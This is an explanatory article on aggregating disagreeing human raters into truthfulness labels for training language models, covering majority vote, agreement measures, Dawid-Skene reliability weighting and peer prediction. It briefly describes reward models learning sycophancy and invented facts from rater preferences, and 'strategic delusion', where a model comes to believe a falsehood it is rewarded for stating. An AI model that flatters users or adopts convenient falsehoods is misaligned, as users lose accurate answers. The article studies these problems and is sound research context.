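# Turning Disagreeing Raters' Judgments into Truthfulness Labels for AI Training

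## How ratings become training labels, and why raters disagree

Truthfulness labels are the values, most often "true" or "false", that developers attach to statements used to train or test AI systems. These systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing. That writing contains many errors, and a model that imitates it well will repeat some of them. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the example of GPT-3, an early model, which answered that humans typically use 10% of their brains.

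To steer a model away from such answers, developers need examples that somebody has judged. The people who judge them are called raters, though some developers also use other models. Each thing they judge is an item, which can be a single claim, a whole answer, or a note attached to a social media post. Several raters usually judge the same item, and they often disagree, so developers need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many ratings into one label. The simplest is majority vote, which gives the item the label that more than half of its raters chose.

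### From a claim to a trained model

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked models drawn from a pool of eleven 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model replied that there is normally a fee.

Another model split each answer into atomic claims, each a single proposition that a rater can check on its own. The researchers ran a web search for each claim and kept only pages from 1,397 domains they had approved beforehand, including those of governments, newspapers and listed companies. Three professional annotators then marked the claim Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Info as of a fixed date, 15 February 2026. One claim was labelled Refuted because an approved page stated that ambulance users in Japan pay nothing.

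The aggregation rule here gave a definite verdict priority over Not Enough Info, because a definite verdict came with a passage of evidence. One annotator who found the right page could therefore override two who had not. The majority decided only when some annotators chose Supported and others chose Refuted. The rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two further annotators discussed the rest. The work cost about $7.50 per claim. The field calls the resulting labels ground truth, meaning that developers treat them as correct even if they are wrong.

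Niwa and colleagues built their labels to test automated fact-checkers. Developers can also use such labels to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score for it, and shifts towards text that scores higher. Training requires scores for more outputs than human raters can judge, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. They then use its scores to train the first model.

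In practice most of the ratings behind reward models are comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better and by how much. Some early projects used an eight-step scale, but, as Lambert, in *Preference Data*, explains, developers still reduced the mark to a binary signal before training. Where several people have rated the same pair, standard practice according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, is to take the majority vote first. The usual reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to

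P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A preference label is weaker than a truth label because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. For example, raters may prefer an answer that invents an ambulance fee but gives the correct emergency number over one that gets both wrong. The reward model then learns to score the whole answer higher, including the invented fee. Raters also tend to favour answers that flatter them or agree with their existing beliefs, a bias known as sycophancy.

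### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. If a model "believes" in the ambulance fee and says so, it is honest but untruthful. Raters can check truthfulness against the facts, but to check honesty they would need to know what the model believes. It is unclear whether a system like GPT-3 has beliefs at all, or how to read them if it does.

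Training for honesty alone has a further weakness, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. If training rewards a model both for being honest and for stating a particular falsehood, the model can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. They therefore prefer a standard of truthfulness, softened because nobody knows every truth. Under this standard, a system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

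The same distinction applies to raters. A rater who sincerely reports a mistaken belief is honest but gives a wrong rating, and incentives to be sincere will not correct it.

### How often raters agree

Raw percentages of agreement mislead when one answer dominates. Two raters who each say "acceptable" 98% of the time will agree on almost everything, even if both choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgments where chance predicted 97.77%, giving a kappa of −0.010.

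People agree well on short factual answers by either measure. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of answers across three question-answering datasets, with kappa between 0.76 and 0.91. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both checked against cited sources. When Niwa and colleagues had two new annotators relabel 50 claims, both matched the original label on 94%. But the new annotators saw the passage the first team had relied on, so the figure measures how consistently people read the same evidence, not whether they would have found it.

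Raters agree less on contested subjects. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five raters judged 30 model responses for historical revisionism and reached only 0.560 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure. Agreement is lower still when raters choose which of two answers they prefer. Zhang and colleagues examined two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 answer pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). They counted a pair as divided when raters disagreed about which answer was better, excluding ties and slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided and the weighted kappa was 0.268; in HelpSteer2, 24% were divided and it was 0.389. These coefficients are not strictly comparable across studies, and several of the samples are tiny, but the gap in agreement between looking up a fact and choosing an answer is too wide to be explained by measurement differences alone.

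Some disagreement arises before rating begins, when annotators split a text into separate claims. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), annotators did this with German administrative documents and still differed widely after several rounds of increasingly detailed guidelines, especially on how finely to divide the text.

### Causes of disagreement

Researchers long treated disagreement as measurement error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises the objection that raters may also differ because a text is ambiguous, they interpret it differently, or they hold different values. For factual items, it helps to separate five causes of disagreement because they need different remedies.

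Carelessness is the simplest cause of disagreement. Another claim in the Japanese dataset is that no decision to abolish a certain gift tax exemption in 2024 has been announced. The claim is correct, but a hurried rater who misses the "no" will mark it Refuted. Inconsistency in a rater's own answers can be a sign of carelessness, but a rater with no settled view will also give inconsistent answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses such inconsistency to check whether recorded preferences are valid.

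Raters may also have seen different evidence. If one reads last year's company report and another reads this morning's news, they can disagree about whether Alice is the chief executive of Company X without either making a mistake. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they fixed a date and gave all annotators the same pages.

Ambiguous wording is harder to remove. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each reading separately and weighting it by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. If nine listeners in ten think of height, the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Raters can also disagree because they set different thresholds for the same category. In *Auditing the Reliability of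 Multimodal Generative Search*, a model used as a rater rejected 12 claims that a human had accepted, apparently because it applied the category "overstated" more strictly.

The fourth cause is loyalty to a camp, a group of raters who tend to agree with each other and disagree with another group. A loyal rater may read a rival's claim strictly and an ally's loosely. In an online discussion of the paper *Truthful AI*, a commenter accused the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact of doing this. PolitiFact had rated Donald Trump's claim that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot False, and Joe Biden's claim that vaccinated people "cannot spread" the coronavirus Half True, although both are universal claims with known exceptions. Someone replied that "whatsoever" rules out the loose reading and "cannot" does not, so Trump's claim deserved the somewhat harsher verdict. Either explanation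 fits the two verdicts, and ratings alone seldom show whether loyalty or wording caused a split.

Finally, what looks like a request for information may also call for a value judgment. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer lists some, and the other states that physical discipline is not acceptable. Raters who agree on every fact about animal behaviour can still disagree about what is acceptable.

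It is uncertain how much of the disagreement each cause accounts for. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people mostly on the texts that people also disagree about, and inferred that much of the disagreement comes from the text or the instructions. That is plausible, but models trained on human writing may share human confusions, which would produce a similar pattern.

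Majority vote corrects careless mistakes well when raters make them independently. If three such raters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, and adding more raters raises the figure further. But raters who belong to the same camp, rely on the same misleading source or interpret a word the same way make the same mistakes, and a hundred of them may be little better than one. On a question of values, such as how it is acceptable to treat a pet, more votes only measure how popular an opinion is.

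### Why not appoint an arbiter?

An alternative is to let a trusted body decide. Evans and colleagues describe certification bodies, which would assess an AI system before release, and adjudication bodies, which would rule on statements that somebody challenges afterwards. Either could rely on a small group of experts, a dispersed crowd like Wikipedia's editors, or other AI systems. Where evaluators cannot settle a question, such as how minimum wage laws affect unemployment, they would penalise overconfident statements and let suitably hedged ones pass. They would also mark many verdicts as provisional and keep re-examining them.

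The proposal includes a warning that refers to the "Ministry of Truth" in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a politicised field, someone could appoint sympathetic judges. Later judges might then follow the early rulings, or rely on AI systems approved under those rulings, so the distortion would persist after the people who introduced it had gone.

A commenter in *Truthful AI* argued that prestigious bodies might train AI systems to be "truthful" in a sense that in practice means keeping to the party line. People would trust those systems more than a chatbot of no particular reputation because the bodies had certified them, so a standard could do more harm than having none. Defenders replied in the same thread that critics should compare a body's whole record with the alternatives instead of citing its worst verdicts. They added that many questions people ask, such as those about science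 or local matters, are not controversial, yet AI systems still said false things about them.

That reply is convincing for ambulance fees but much less so for contested items, which are the ones that give people a motive to capture the arbiter. Evans and colleagues consider spreading the power over several bodies, though they concede that this raises the odds that someone captures at least one. They also suggest decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. Prediction markets work best when events soon show who was right, but a dispute over the minimum wage can run for decades.

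A panel of raters still relies on authority. The three Japanese annotators judged independently, but they could use only sources from approved domains. One group of those domains covers national and local government, universities, companies and other incorporated organisations. National government sites supplied 38% of the links that the annotators cited from that group. Twelve of the 85 questions concerned nuclear energy, and a reader who distrusts the Japanese government on that subject would object to the list of sources, however closely the annotators agreed.

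### Two items with the same vote

In a small example of the choice between aggregation rules, 80 raters from camp P and 20 from camp Q all rate two items.

| | Endorsements from P (80 raters) | Endorsements from Q (20 raters) | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Item B | 64 | 16 | 80% |

Majority vote labels both items true by the same margin, but 80% of each camp endorses B, while everyone in P endorses A and everyone in Q rejects it. P's members may endorse A out of loyalty, or Q's members may reject it out of loyalty. P may also have seen evidence that Q has not, or the item may depend on a value that only P holds. The label for A also depends on who is recruited. If the pool had 20 raters from P and 80 from Q, and each camp voted as before, support for A would fall to 20% and majority vote would label it false, while support for B would stay at 80%.

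There are five competing views on how to handle such ratings. The oldest treats disagreement as error and gives more weight to reliable raters, meaning those whose judgments depend strongly on whether the item is true. Peer prediction scores each rater's report by its statistical relation to other raters' reports, without needing a known answer. Bridging, which Community Notes on X uses to select user-written notes to display on posts, gives a high score only to items supported by raters who usually disagree. A fourth approach keeps the disagreement by using a soft label, which records a distribution over answers instead of a single answer. The fifth defers to experts, such as professional fact-checkers, and values lay ratings only to the extent that they match expert verdicts.

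## Treating disagreement as error: weighting raters by estimated reliability

The claim that ambulance users in Japan normally pay a fee is either true or false on a given date, so if two raters disagree about it, one of them is wrong. The oldest approach to disagreement starts from this fact, and in its strongest form it needs no arbiter to decide who is right. Raters who find the right answer agree with each other because there is only one, whereas careless or ill-informed raters tend to make mistakes on different items. Over a few hundred items, a developer can see from the pattern of agreement which raters are usually right and give them more weight.

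Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, tested this inference by simulation. They generated about 100,000 artificial raters, each with its own probability of choosing the right answer from three options, and sorted them into small groups. Under every distribution of ability they tried, answers with more support within a group were much more likely to be correct. The raters who gave those answers also tended to be more competent, although the strength of that link ranged from very weak to very strong. The simulation assumed that raters answer independently and share no bias, and much of the case for and against reliability weighting depends on that assumption.

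### Condorcet's theorem and unequal raters

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem on how majority vote can correct independent mistakes. It assumes that a question has two possible answers and that each member of a group has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Under these conditions, as the group grows through odd sizes (which avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

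The theorem requires raters of equal ability. When their abilities differ, majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater alone. If three independent raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their majority is right 79% of the time, so a developer would do better to use only the strongest rater's judgments.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine them. Suppose the strong rater calls a claim true, the other two call it false, and the developer has no prior reason to favour either answer, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Each vote multiplies the odds by the probability of that vote if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The strong rater's "true" contributes 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each weak rater's "false" contributes 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The result is

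1 × 9 × (2/3)² = 4,

or 4 to 1 that the claim is true, a probability of 80%, although most of the raters said otherwise.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. A rater of accuracy a gets the weight ln(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "true" counts as evidence for "false". It takes six raters of accuracy 0.6 to outvote one of accuracy 0.9.

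### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The example assumed that the developer knew the three accuracies. In practice, the developer can't measure them against correct labels, because those labels are what it is trying to produce. It can instead estimate them from how often the raters agree with each other, at least if the raters' errors are independent.

To see how, suppose each rater is as accurate on true claims as on false ones, and write s = 2a − 1, so that s is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect rater. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. A little algebra then gives, for raters i and j,

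2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = s_i × s_j.

The three raters above have s-values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The strong rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the two weak raters agree with each other on 52%. A developer who saw only these three percentages could calculate that s₁² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64, so s₁ = 0.8 and the first rater's accuracy is 0.9. The strong rater can be identified because the others agree with that rater more than with each other.

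The square root could also be −0.8. Three raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same rates of agreement, so the developer has to assume that the raters are, on the whole, better than chance.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the general method to address errors in patient records, where nobody knows the patient's "true" response. Their model allows any number of categories and describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true category and one column for each answer. Each entry is the probability that the rater gives the column's answer when the item belongs to the row's category.

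For true/false labels, a rater's confusion matrix reduces to two numbers: the share of true claims the rater calls true and the share of false claims the rater calls false. Keeping them separate matters when a rater is much better at one than the other. Suppose a credulous rater accepts 95% of true claims but rejects only 60% of false ones. A "true" from this rater is weak evidence, at 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1, while a "false" is strong evidence, at 0.60/0.05, or 12 to 1, because the rater rarely rejects true claims. The drawback of this detail is that K categories require K(K − 1) separate numbers per rater, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) sets out, so a five-point truthfulness scale requires 20.

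Dawid and Skene fitted the model with expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two calculations. EM needs a first guess at the labels. According to *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021), this is usually the majority vote.

The maximisation step recomputes each rater's confusion matrix from the current, provisional labels. Suppose a rater has judged three claims whose current probabilities of being true are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, calling the first two true and the third false. The procedure counts the first claim as 0.9 of a true claim and 0.1 of a false one, and splits the other two in the same way. The three add up to 2.0 true claims, of which the rater accepted 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, or 85%, and 1.0 false claims, of which the rater rejected 0.7, or 70%.

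The expectation step holds the confusion matrices fixed and recomputes the probability of each label:

P(truth is k) ∝ π_k × C₁(k, x₁) × C₂(k, x₂) × …

Here π_k is the estimated share of items in category k, x_j is rater j's answer, and C_j(k, x_j) is the entry in rater j's matrix for that answer when the truth is k. The formula extends the calculation that gave 4 to 1 above to more categories and uneven base rates. The product includes only raters who rated the item, and the documentation for the statistical software Stan describes the extension to raters who skip items as relatively straightforward. The two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

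Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure", but it can settle on a local maximum that is not the highest one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the function EM maximises is non-convex, which makes a good result hard to guarantee. The result therefore depends partly on the starting guess and any prior assumptions. Starting from majority vote usually avoids the mirror-image solution, in which most raters are treated as mostly wrong.

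With very few raters, the results depend mostly on those assumptions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models' classifications of code comments. Two raters yield only one rate of agreement, which is not enough to determine both accuracies. For example, 58% agreement is consistent with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, but also with 0.7 for each model. The researchers started the procedure from 400 human labels and used a prior assumption that each model is more often right than wrong. Without some such information, they could not have told from the data which model to trust.

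### Difficult items

Under the Dawid–Skene model a rater's answer depends on the item only through its true category, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) spells out. A rater would then be as likely to get the capital of France right as the date of an obscure treaty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped this assumption in a model called GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". It gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

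1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 55% of the time on a hard item with β = 0.1. Missing an easy item therefore lowers a rater's estimated α much more than missing a hard one. A rater with a negative α tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps deliberately.

Easiness in GLAD is always positive, so a hard item can lower a competent rater's chance of being right towards 50% but not below it. Some false claims are persuasive enough that most sensible people believe them, such as the claim that humans typically use 10% of their brains. GLAD cannot represent an item that raters with ability above zero usually get wrong, so it treats their agreement on the wrong answer as good evidence for that answer.

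Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added information from the items themselves. Their method trains a classifier while estimating each rater's two error rates, and uses the classifier's prediction instead of a fixed prior when combining the votes. If claims with a certain wording have usually turned out false, the method treats a new claim with that wording as probably false before counting its votes. This can let a lone expert's judgment prevail over a majority of novices. But the classifier learns from labels it helped produce, so an error that many raters share can enter both the classifier and the labels.

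### A test on 1,200 claims

In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) compared many of these rules on the same ratings. They wrote 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, on six subjects including geography and sports. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s. Participants, all self-identified US citizens recruited online, had 20 seconds per claim to mark the probability that it was true on a bar from 0% to 100%. The researchers excluded anyone who failed on very easy claims such as "All fish can fly". The final sample was 376 people, who each rated every claim over six sessions, for a total of 451,200 ratings.

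An aggregation rule's result counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. The researchers also removed some of the ratings to see how each rule performed with fewer per claim.

| Rule | Known answers used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater chosen at random | None | About 62% |
| Majority vote | None | Close to 70% with 10 or more ratings |
| Average of the probabilities | None | About 73% with 10 ratings, 75% with 100 |
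| Average of the log odds | None | About 77% with 50 or more ratings |
| Average of log odds, corrected for each rater | 600 | About 82% with 50 or more ratings |
| Model of each rater, fitted by EM | None | About 83% with 50 or more ratings |

Majority vote treats a rating of 51% like one of 99%, so averaging the probabilities helps by giving confident raters more influence. Averaging the log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), gives them even more. Suppose three people rate a claim at 99%, 30% and 20%. The average probability is just under 50%, so the claim counts as false. The average of the log odds corresponds to about 69%, so the claim counts as true. This is because a rating of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which outweigh the other two raters' milder doubts on the log odds scale.

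That makes sense only if the person who says 99% has good grounds, but the participants were overconfident on average. The next rule in the table therefore corrected each rater's ratings, using 600 claims with known answers to estimate the rater's bias and how much they exaggerated. If a rater doubles the log odds, the rule shrinks a rating of 90% to 75%. If a rater's answers bear no relation to the truth, it shrinks them all to 50%, and they no longer affect the result. Applying one correction to everybody did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from correcting each rater separately.

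The last rule is closely related to Dawid and Skene's. It divides the probability bar into five equal bins and estimates how often each rater uses each bin for true claims and for false ones. Although it used no answer key, Stinson and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between it and the rule trained on 600 answers. It also outperformed the original Dawid–Skene model, which they fitted to the same ratings after reducing each to true or false.

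This strongly supports the idea that agreement can reveal reliability, although even the best rule mislabelled about one claim in six. The conditions were also favourable. The claims were mostly about things people look up rather than argue over, and each participant rated hundreds of them, far more than a typical user of a public platform would. Stinson and colleagues varied the feedback and offered some participants imaginary coins that rewarded over- or underconfidence, with no significant effect on the results, but this is weak evidence about how people with a real stake in the verdict would behave.

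The result for majority vote also shows how far real raters are from those Condorcet assumed. If 101 raters were each right 62% of the time independently, their majority would be right about 99% of the time. The actual majority's accuracy levelled off near 70%. Unequal ability cannot explain the gap, because a large group's majority accuracy depends on the raters' average accuracy, which was 62%. Most people probably leaned the wrong way on about three claims in ten, so adding more people of the same kind would not have corrected those errors.

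### When raters share a mistake

Stinson and colleagues found a symptom of the same problem in the confidence of the combined judgments. If raters have independent evidence and state their probabilities accurately, the correct way to combine them under Bayes' rule is to add their log odds, not average them. The sum and the average fall on the same side of 50%, so the two rules are equally accurate, but the sum grows with every rater. Fifty people who each think a claim is 60% likely produce combined odds of 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million to 1. In the experiment, the summed log odds were far too confident, because the sum counted the same evidence many times when people had read the same books or heard the same rumours. The averages were not confident enough, because averaging treats all the raters as if they shared one body of evidence.

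The EM models multiply votes together in the same way, so they too were overconfident. For example, ten raters with accuracy 0.6 might all call a claim true when the prior odds are even. If they judged independently, the odds that the claim is true are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. If all ten copied one source that is right 60% of the time, the ratings would look the same, but they would count as only one vote and the probability would be 60%.

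Even infrequent copying can do damage when raters are weak, because their unanimity is then often better evidence of a common source than of the truth. Suppose the ten judge independently on 90% of items and repeat a common source on the other 10%. Ten independent raters of this quality are unanimously right on only about 0.6% of items, so nearly all the unanimous verdicts come from the copied items. When the ten agree on "true", they are right 62% of the time. If they copied on only 1% of items, the figure would still be about 74%.

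Even raters who vote in secret can "copy" in this sense, because common causes such as a shared source still link their errors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Statisticians can restore independence in theory by considering only items on which all the common causes take the same form. But some of those items will have misleading evidence, and on them each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. The assumptions of independence and competence are therefore in tension, and realistic situations seldom satisfy both.

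A later version of the jury theorem assumes only that conditions, such as the evidence raters share, favour the truth more often than they mislead. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%. If the shared evidence favours the right answer on 85% of questions and the wrong answer on the other 15%, the majority of a very large group will be right 85% of the time.

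Reliability weighting can increase, rather than reduce, the influence of raters who follow a bad source, because it estimates reliability from agreement and these raters agree with one another. For example, three of five raters might form a camp that always votes with a source that is right 60% of the time, while the other two judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. EM starts from majority vote, which the camp wins on every item, so the first maximisation step estimates that the camp's members are right 100% of the time. It estimates that each independent rater is right on only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of items, which is how often that rater agrees with the camp.

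In the next expectation step, the camp's ratings alone determine the labels, and the following maximisation step again estimates the camp's accuracy as perfect. The procedure has then converged, with the worst raters rated the most reliable. This solution also fits the data best under the model, so a better search would not help. If raters make errors independently, as the model assumes, three people are extremely unlikely to agree every time unless all three are nearly always right.

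Members of camps in real rating pools agree with each other less consistently, and a strong enough set of independent raters can outweigh a camp whose members are only loosely aligned, but the error is in the same direction. If the larger camp P and the smaller camp Q split on many items as completely as they did on item A in the earlier example, the method will give Q's members low reliability estimates, whether P is better informed or only larger.

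EM will reach the same kind of conclusion when a question has no correct answer, because it does not check whether one exists. The jury theorems apply only to questions that have a correct answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may not have one. Given ratings of whether it is acceptable to discipline a pet physically, EM will return a label, a probability close to 1 for that label, and an error rate for each rater who holds the minority view.

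### What known answers can repair

A small set of items with independently established answers can break the circularity. In the example of five raters, a developer could include 50 such items. Each member of the camp would get about 30 right, and each independent rater about 40. The sampling error on each rater's accuracy would be six or seven percentage points, so the developer could probably tell that the camp is less accurate but could not measure the gap precisely. Ten items would be too few. During EM, the developer can hold the labels of the known items at their established answers, so that the camp's votes no longer decide them. The corrected error rates then apply to the remaining items as well. Developers can also use these reliability weights inside a bridging model.

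Knowing each rater's true accuracy solves only part of the problem. Suppose the developer knows that the camp's members are right 60% of the time and the independents 80%. If the two independents call a claim false and three camp members call it true, the independents win by odds of 16 to about 3.4. But if ten camp members call it true, their combined odds are about 58, and the camp wins again. Every individual weight is correct, but the calculation wrongly counts the camp ten times.

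To correct that, a developer has to know which raters tend to be wrong together. The fix is simple when the dependence is obvious. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading microscope slides of tissue, takes repeated votes from a single model, one for each view of a slide. It adapts the Dawid–Skene method by reducing the weight of each vote so that all the views of one slide together count as one vote. Without any labels, the adapted method still recovered the slide-reading model's main confusions, such as classifying heart tissue as muscle. The same caution applies when a developer asks one language model about a claim 20 times, because the answers are not 20 independent votes.

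Dependence between people is harder to measure. Some methods estimate it, but Stinson and colleagues point out that in a large pool any two people may have rated few or no items in common. They recommend adjusting the final probabilities instead. They used about 100 claims of known truth to estimate how overconfident each rule's probabilities were, and the adjustment held up on 950 other claims. After adjustment, about 80% of the claims labelled 80% likely to be true are true, on average. The developer still cannot tell which of two unanimous verdicts came from independent judgment and which from a common source, since both start with the same probability and receive the same adjustment.

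The questions with known answers also have to resemble the items in dispute. A camp that rates geography claims carefully may be careless about a politician it dislikes, so a geography test would overstate its reliability on political claims. Stinson and colleagues suggest models that estimate each person's reliability separately for different kinds of claim, but these would need much more data from everyone. They also warn that a manipulator could earn a high reliability score by rating many claims accurately, then use the added weight to sway the labels on the few that matter.

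Known answers are hardest to supply on contested subjects. Raters in the same camp are most likely to share mistakes there, and the losing side may reject whoever decides the answers.

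## Scoring raters against one another: peer prediction

Reliability weighting methods such as Dawid and Skene's can discount a careless rater's judgments after they are collected, but they give raters no reason to be careful. A rater who expects to be compared with the majority may simply report what the majority is likely to say. Peer prediction addresses these incentives. Its central claim is that a developer who knows none of the answers can still pay raters so that each does best by reporting honestly. If this works, the developer can collect informative ratings without an arbiter or an answer key.

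### Why agreement is the wrong thing to pay for

Paying a bonus whenever two raters agree fails to reward honest reports when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 90% of the claims in a batch are true, and each rater's check gives the right result 80% of the time. Alice's check comes out "false". False claims are rare, so this one is still 69% likely to be true, and the chance that Bob's independent check comes out "true" is 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2, or about 62%. If Bob reports his result, Alice is more likely to earn the bonus by saying "true" than by reporting what she found.

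Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, avoid this by treating Alice's report as a forecast of Bob's. In the example, a report of "false" implies a 62% chance that Bob will say "true", and a report of "true" implies a 78% chance. Once Bob has reported, the system grades the implied forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Alice believes 62%, so an honest "false" has an expected score of −0.67, against −0.74 for "true". (Adding a constant turns these scores into positive payments.)

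Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if Bob reports honestly, Alice cannot gain by reporting dishonestly, and vice versa. Miller and colleagues add that larger payments can also motivate raters to do the checking.

The calculation works only if the system has the correct figures, 90% and 80%. If its figure for the share of true claims were 50% instead of 90%, it would treat "true" as a 68% forecast and "false" as a 32% forecast. Alice's real estimate of 62% is much closer to 68%, so she would again do better to misreport. The scheme needs a common prior, meaning that the raters and the system all start from the same probabilities. Two camps that disagree about how often a politician lies do not have one. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, by Witkowski and Parkes, calls the dependence on a common prior a significant obstacle to using the method.

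Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone says "true" without reading the claim, Alice's best response is to say "true" as well, because her implied forecast then succeeds every time. Each rater scores −0.24 per claim this way, which takes no effort and is better than the average of −0.56 for honest work.

### Comparing answers across many items

Multi-task mechanisms remove that temptation by having each rater judge several items. The simplest one pays Alice based on how often she agrees with Bob on the same claim, minus how often her rating of one claim matches his rating of a different claim. If both always say "true", both rates are 100% and the payment is zero. Honest raters in the example agree 68% of the time on the same claim and 61.5% of the time on different claims, so they earn a small positive amount. The system no longer needs a prior because it measures both rates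 directly from the ratings.

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) goes further and makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other rater does. For yes/no questions, the mechanism needs only four items. It splits the items in half, counts the two raters' pairs of answers in a two-by-two table for each half, and pays the product of the tables' determinants. The determinant of a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, which averages zero if one rater's answers are unrelated to the other's.

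These guarantees assume that the items are statistically alike and that a rater follows one strategy on all of them. A rater who is honest about everything except one politician violates the second assumption. The proofs also assume that each rater has only one piece of information per item, but real raters have several and can coordinate on the wrong one. On a batch where half the claims are true, honest raters with 80% accuracy earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per claim under the simple mechanism. If they say "true" whenever a claim flatters their party, and half of the claims do, they always agree on the same claim and agree half the time on different ones. They then earn 0.50 per claim, nearly three times as much, for ratings that contain no information about the truth.

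### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, dealt with the unknown prior by asking each rater for two things: an answer, and a prediction of what share of raters will give each answer. A rater who gives answer k scores

ln(x̄_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ_j x̄_j ln(y_j / x̄_j).

x̄_k is the share of raters who gave answer k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it. The sum runs over every possible answer j, y_j is this rater's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first term is the information score, which is positive if the rater's answer is more common than the raters collectively predicted. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

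Suppose 65% of raters answer "yes" to a question, and every rater predicted that 75% would. Those who said "yes" get an information score of ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14, and those who said "no" get ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34. Everyone loses 0.02α for the inaccurate prediction.

The method rewards honesty because a rater's own opinion is evidence about other people's opinions. Someone who finds a post misleading knows of at least one person who does, so by Bayes' rule they should expect that view to be more common than people without it expect. Raters should therefore expect others to underestimate how many people share their opinion, which gives their true opinion the best expected score. This applies even to raters who know they are in a minority, so the method, as Prelec puts it, "removes all bias in favor of consensus". The system does not need to know the prior, but the raters must share one, and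 there must be enough of them that one person's answer barely changes the averages.

### The surprisingly popular answer

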